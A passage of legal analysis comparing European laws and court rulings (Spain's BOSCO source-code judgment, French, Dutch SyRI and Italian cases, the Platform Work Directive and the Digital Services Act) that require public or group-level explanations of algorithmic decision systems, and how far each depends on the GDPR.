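The objection is strongest against turning Article 15 into a right held by groups, because a court would have to give "the data subject" a meaning that the rest of the GDPR does not support. It is weaker against fuller use of Articles 35 and 58, which already require the lender to assess its system and allow the authority to demand the records. A duty to publish approval rates for the main groups of applicants would add fairly little work, but lawmakers would have to create that duty.

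## Where does the law already require explanations to groups or the public?

The GDPR does not entitle recent movers to learn how a lender treats them as a group, but several other laws and court rulings already require public bodies, and some companies, to explain their systems to people who have no decision of their own to contest. A 2025 Spanish judgment about a program called BOSCO goes especially far.

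### Spain: the source code of BOSCO

Spain's *bono social* gives poor households and other vulnerable customers a discount on their electricity bills. A customer applies to her electricity company, which enters her details in BOSCO, a government computer program. BOSCO checks whether she meets the legal conditions and returns a yes or no. The company has to follow that result, and BOSCO doesn't give a reason when it rejects an application.

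Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that 1.1 million people received the discount out of a possible 5.5 million, when the government had expected 2.5 million. It attributes the low number to a complicated procedure, faults in BOSCO and the lack of information about refusals, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

In 2018 Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council, which hears complaints about refused requests, granted everything except the code. Two courts upheld that decision, in 2021 and 2024. The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, reversed them in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and ordered the government to hand over the code.

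Civio relied on Spain's 2013 transparency act, a freedom of information law, not the GDPR. Anyone may use the act to request information that a public body holds, without giving a reason, so Civio did not need to have applied for a discount or to represent anyone who had.

The judges based much of their reasoning on democracy. They traced the right of access to Article 105(b) of the Spanish constitution, and held that access lets citizens take part in public affairs, criticise those in power and check that officials obey the law. From this they derived a principle of "algorithmic transparency", under which authorities that automate decisions must explain in understandable terms how their algorithms work, so that citizens can scrutinise them. The principle is close to Lazar's argument that people must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately, although the court based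 it on the constitution and earlier case law.

Their other main argument was about legality. BOSCO's code is supposed to translate the legal conditions for the discount into computer instructions. An official who refuses someone a benefit has to give reasons, and when a program is used to refuse it, the reasons are in the parameters its programmers chose. The Tribunal Supremo concluded that the ministry's description of what BOSCO does was not enough, because nobody could use it to check in detail that the program follows the law.

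For example, suppose the law grants the discount to households with an income of up to €12,000, but a programmer writes "less than 12,000". BOSCO would then refuse every household with an income of exactly €12,000. The ministry would probably say, correctly, that BOSCO checks income against the legal limit, and people could find the mistake only by reading the code or running a well-chosen test.

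Civio had already found errors without the code. It told the court that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not mention. The code would let Civio look for other errors systematically.

The government's main objection was security. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the government claimed in a report that someone who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, mine cryptocurrency on them and reach the tax agency's data. It also warned that attackers could find out which applicants had a disability or had suffered domestic violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more serious.

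The judges could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried risks, but they held that this was not enough on its own to justify secrecy. All programs carry such risks, so nobody could ever obtain source code if they were enough. The transparency act instead requires authorities to weigh the interests in each case, which the lower court had not done. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also improve security, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data.

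This is a convincing answer to a blanket refusal, but it is less conclusive about BOSCO itself because the court did not examine any particular weakness in the program. The court found that the government had described the risks too vaguely, and that the program they concerned had a narrow task. In effect, an authority that wants to keep code secret has to identify a specific danger.

The government also relied on its copyright. The court accepted that BOSCO was protected by copyright, but thought the copyright deserved less weight than it would in a competitive market, because the state had created the program to carry out a public duty. If the government feared misuse, it could impose conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality. The court's order contains no such conditions. If the government imposed strict conditions, the public would have to rely on Civio's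 account of what it found.

The Tribunal Supremo also distinguished this kind of access from the GDPR's right, writing that the GDPR's duty to explain is not the same as a duty to disclose source code, although it does not rule out disclosure. Spain's data protection authority had decided in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions under Article 22, so a refused applicant may be entitled to an explanation of her own case. A widow can use the GDPR to learn why BOSCO refused her, whereas Civio could use the code to check how it treats widows in general.

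### What happened after the BOSCO ruling

Civio (2025) welcomed the judgment as a giant step towards algorithmic transparency, and Wisner Glusko calls it a turning point in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*. But Civio reports that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025 and that enforcing the ruling was one of its goals for 2026. The case documents listed in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, on Civio's website, include the judgment and the ministry's functional analysis of BOSCO, but not the code.

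This delay is not unusual in Spain. Between 2015 and March 2025, Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had not obeyed and 942 that regional and local bodies had not. CK's experience in Austria was similar, so a right held by the public seems no easier to enforce than an individual one.

Other authorities have continued to resist disclosure. The regional government of Galicia uses an AI system to match unemployed people with job offers. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), the government and the regional transparency commission refused to release the model, and Civio appealed to Galicia's high court. Both bodies replied that the government would lose its "return on investment" if the model were published, and cited unspecified security problems.

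The BOSCO judgment should help Civio against the security argument, since the Tribunal Supremo rejected a similarly general one, but it may help less on other points. The BOSCO software applies conditions set by law, so Civio can compare its code with the legal text. A model that predicts which job suits someone may have learned its rules from data, and there may be no legal text to compare them with. The democratic argument would still apply, but a court would have to decide whether citizens need the whole model or only an account of what it was trained to do and how well it does it. The Tribunal Supremo said only that transparency may sometimes require access to source code.

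### France: duties to individuals and to the public

France introduced similar duties by statute. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016 gives individuals a right to an explanation even when an official made the decision with an algorithm's help, so it covers many cases that the GDPR excludes by limiting its right to "solely" automated decisions.

The act also created two duties to the public. Public bodies with at least 50 staff must publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. They must also treat source code as an administrative document, which anyone may request. Both duties have exceptions, including for public security, trade secrets and the prevention of offences.

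If the invented city with the benefit fraud software were in France, the exception for preventing offences might allow it to keep the details secret. Without that exception, residents could read that a recent move counts towards selection, and a researcher could test the code on invented claimants. But neither duty would require the city to calculate from its records that it investigates movers four times as often as everyone else, and no one else could calculate this without those records.

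A French case shows what people can learn from the code. The national family benefits agency scores recipients to decide whom to check for overpayments. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code for versions of the scoring model used between 2010 and 2018, but not for the version in use when it asked. In 2023 it published an analysis showing that having a low income, being unemployed or living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood raised a person's score. In October 2024 the group and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to end the scoring. The old code gave the organisations evidence for a public argument, though the agency could answer that its current model was different.

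### The French constitutional rulings

In 2018 the French parliament amended the country's data protection act to fit the GDPR and allowed public bodies to take more decisions entirely by algorithm. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, upheld the change on 12 June 2018, subject to limits. If a public body cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the sole basis for a decision about an individual.

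The Council also required public bodies to control their algorithms well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how they applied an algorithm to her. It therefore barred them from basing decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the controller's control and validation. A model that adjusts its weights every night after processing new cases would fail this test. A city could perhaps train a model once, check it and leave it unchanged, but it still could not base decisions solely on that model if it were too complex to explain in detail.

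The right to this explanation belongs to the person the decision is about, so the ruling does not directly help the general public. But it does affect which systems authorities can use on everyone, because an authority should not automate a decision it cannot explain. In this respect, the ruling is stronger than a right to ask questions afterwards.

The Constitutional Council considered the public's own claim to an explanation in its decision of 3 April 2020. French students apply to university through a national platform, Parcoursup, and some universities use software to help rank applications. A special rule allowed universities to give information about their criteria only to applicants. The students' union UNEF wanted to know how the universities used algorithms, but in 2019 the Conseil d'État held that the union had no right to this information because it was not an applicant.

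UNEF then challenged the rule itself. The Constitutional Council recognised, for the first time, a constitutional right of access to public documents. It based this right on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, under which society may ask every public official to account for their administration. The Council held that Parliament could restrict access in order to protect the confidentiality of the selection panels' discussions, but that denying access to everyone except applicants even after the selection was over would be disproportionate.

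The Council therefore upheld the rule on condition that each university publish its criteria after the national admissions procedure ends and state how far it used algorithms to apply them. UNEF did not win access to the source code. The criteria are published too late to help anyone contest that year's result, but future applicants can use them to prepare, and the union can use them to argue that a criterion is unfair.

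Article 15 of the Declaration may be the most useful legal text in these cases for the question of a social right. It gives "society" the right to demand an account, and the Council applied it at the request of a union. However, it covers only public administration, so a French credit agency could not be called to account under it merely because millions of people depend on its scores.

### The Netherlands: secrecy and the right to private life

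The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed SyRI to combine 17 categories of data, including data on work, debts, housing and benefits. Authorities used it only in what they considered problem neighbourhoods. They did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and the state kept the risk model secret, partly because it feared people would adapt their behaviour.

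Several civil society organisations sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life to prevent fraud, but it has to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The court held that the SyRI legislation did not strike this balance because it was not transparent and verifiable enough.

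The secrecy weakened the state's defence. The organisations said SyRI used self-learning methods and profiled people on a large scale, while the state described it as a simple comparison of records. The court could not tell who was right, because the state had not disclosed the model. It also saw a risk that using SyRI only in certain neighbourhoods would reinforce prejudice, and because the indicators were secret, nobody could check whether the safeguards against this worked.

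The court used the GDPR's principles, such as transparency and collecting no more data than necessary, to interpret Article 8. It left open whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. The organisations could therefore win without proving that SyRI had made a decision about anyone. Having to prove this had been a serious obstacle for people with claims against credit agencies.

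The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the government did not appeal. This stopped SyRI but did not give the public an account of how its model had worked. The judgment treated transparency as a condition for using the system and ruled against the state because it had not met that condition. People living in the affected neighbourhoods may well have preferred an end to SyRI over an explanation of it, but those who wanted to know whether it had singled them out unfairly did not get an answer.

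### Italy: algorithms that people can know

The Italian cases began with an algorithm that the education ministry used to assign teachers to schools across the country after a large recruitment drive in 2015. Some teachers had to move to provinces far from home, although lower-ranked colleagues got posts that those teachers would have preferred. Neither the teachers nor the courts could work out why the algorithm had assigned the posts this way.

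In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers in judgment no. 2270. It held that an algorithm used for public decisions must be "knowable", which it regarded as a stronger form of the ordinary duty of transparency. The authority must disclose who designed the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions and which data it treats as relevant. Since a formula alone would mean little to most people, the authority must also explain the legal rule it expresses, and a judge must be able to review all of this.

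The court developed these ideas in December 2019, in judgment no. 8472 and related rulings. It now cited the GDPR's provisions on disclosing the logic of automated decisions, and drew three requirements from EU law: people must be able to know and understand the algorithm, a human must be able to check and correct the decision, and the algorithm must not discriminate. It also rejected commercial secrecy as a defence, reasoning that a company that supplies software for exercising public power accepts that the public authority will have to be open about how the software works.

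These rulings protected teachers whom the algorithm had assigned, so they are closer to an individual right than BOSCO is. But before them, in March 2017, the regional administrative court in Rome had granted a group, a teachers' union, access to the source code of the software that the same ministry used to handle transfers. The ministry had described how the software worked, but the court held, as the Tribunal Supremo did eight years later, that this description was not a substitute for the code.

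Italy has since put the Council of State's principles into its 2023 public procurement code. Authorities must also list on their websites the automated tools they use in awarding and managing contracts. Anyone can consult these lists, but a person who knows that a tool exists may still not know how it chooses a supplier.

### Workers and their representatives

All these claims were against public authorities. Most companies owe no comparable explanation to outsiders, but the EU has made exceptions for companies that manage workers or influence what large numbers of people see online.

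The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) requires companies that organise work through apps, such as Uber, to tell workers' representatives which automated systems they use to monitor people or make decisions about them. The information must include the kinds of decision involved, the main parameters and how much each one matters. Representatives can ask for it at any time, and should receive it before the company introduces a system or makes changes that affect working conditions.

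At least every two years, the company must also evaluate how decisions made or supported by its systems affect workers. It must involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the results. If the representatives need an expert to make sense of this information, a company with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one, provided the cost is proportionate.

The drivers in Amsterdam had to use individual access requests to find out how Uber allocated rides. Under the directive, a union representing employed drivers could ask the company directly, including about the effects on all of them. For example, the evaluation might reveal that drivers over 60 received 20% fewer rides than younger drivers with the same ratings, which an older driver could not learn from an access request that showed only her own rides.

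Under the directive, individual drivers can also obtain an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or merely supported, so there would be no dispute about whether an employee in Kraków had been involved enough. The company must give written reasons if it restricts, suspends or closes a driver's account, and only a human may decide to close it.

Self-employed drivers have most of the individual rights, but only representatives of workers with an employment contract or relationship have the full collective rights. Organisations that represent the self-employed can use some of those collective rights, and only to protect personal data. A company that successfully classifies its drivers as self-employed can therefore limit what their association learns. The directive tries to stop companies from abusing this by requiring countries to presume employment when the facts indicate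 that the company controls the work.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. That deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge how platforms comply. As with the Consumer Credit Directive, drivers in countries that missed the deadline will generally have to wait for a national law.

Earlier national laws give some idea of what to expect. Since 2021, all Spanish companies with a works council, not only platforms, have had to tell it about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or dismissal. Italy introduced a duty in 2022 to inform workers and unions about automated systems. When the delivery company Foodinho withheld this information, unions had to go to court to get it, but they did not need to find a rider with a decision to contest. A court in Palermo ordered Foodinho to give them the information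 in June 2023.

### Users and researchers on online platforms

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain their recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show. Their terms and conditions must set out in plain language the main parameters these systems use and the reasons for their relative importance. Anyone can read these terms, including people who have never used the platform.

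Such a description may be accurate and still reveal little about a system's effects. For example, a video platform could state that it mainly recommends videos a user is likely to watch to the end. Parents worried about eating disorders would want to know how often this leads teenagers to videos that encourage extreme dieting, but they could not learn that from the platform's list of parameters.

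The act imposes stricter duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create for society, including risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights. They must also commission independent audits and publish reports on the assessments and audits, though they can remove confidential information. Regulators can require them to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms.

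Article 40 adds a right of access for researchers. A national regulator can require one of these platforms to give approved researchers non-public data to study risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way of providing suitable data.

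In the video platform example, a researcher could request anonymised records of what the platform recommended to 100,000 teenagers and compare the results for those who had watched one dieting video with those for teenagers who had not. The public would receive her findings without having to analyse the records. This is a practical way to inform the public, since most people cannot interpret technical information, but it largely leaves researchers and regulators to choose the questions.

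The detailed rules for this access took effect only on 29 October 2025, so evidence about results is limited. Large companies have resisted a simpler duty, in force for longer, to let researchers use data that are already public on their platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over this duty, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Researchers will probably find it even harder to get data that platforms have never published.

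### How much depends on the GDPR?

The table compares these laws and rulings by who can rely on them and by their legal basis.

| | Who can use it | Who owes the information | What they must disclose | Main legal basis | Role of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, 2025 | Anyone, here Civio | Spanish government | Source code | Freedom of information, constitution | Court distinguishes it from access to code |
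| French act of 2016 (public duties) | Anyone | Public bodies | Rules of main algorithms, source code on request | Administrative law, freedom of information | None |
| French ruling of 2018 | Person decided about | Public bodies | How the algorithm was applied to her | Constitution | Statute under review adapted French law to it |
| French ruling of 2020 | The public | Universities | Criteria and extent of algorithm use | Constitution | None |
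| SyRI, 2020 | Organisations able to sue | Dutch state | Enough for people and courts to check the system | Right to private life | Helps to interpret that right |
| Italian rulings of 2019 | People decided about | Public authorities | How the algorithm works and the rule behind it | Administrative law | Supports the December rulings |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers and representatives | Platform companies | Parameters, their importance, effects on workers | Labour law and data protection | Directive adds to its rules |
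| Digital Services Act | The public, approved researchers | Online platforms | Main parameters, risk reports, data for research | Rules for the EU's internal market | Supplies the definition of profiling |

The GDPR plays a significant part in four of the eight, though it is not the main basis for any of them. The four are the French ruling of 2018, SyRI, the Italian rulings of December 2019 and the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted under its powers over both working conditions and data protection. The SyRI judges used the GDPR's general principles, not its right to an explanation. The Italian Council of State had already ruled in April 2019, based on ordinary administrative law, that algorithms must be knowable.

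Of these, BOSCO, the public duties in the French act and the ruling of 2020 give the public the strongest claims against the state, and all three come from the law on access to public documents. Citizens had rights of access long before governments used algorithms. The main change was that courts and legislators began to treat source code and selection criteria like any other documents. Civio and UNEF would therefore keep their claims even if the EU repealed Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

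The GDPR's right would still explain a decision about a particular person, which these laws mostly do not. A freedom of information request for BOSCO's code would not show a particular widow which of her records led to the refusal, because the code contains none of her data. Such a request would not work against a private lender either. The GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act cover private companies in general, but they give explanations only to the person affected. The laws that require explanations to groups or the public apply either to the state or to particular kinds of company. The recent movers therefore have no right to an explanation as a group, because the lender is not a public body, their employer or a platform that recommends videos.
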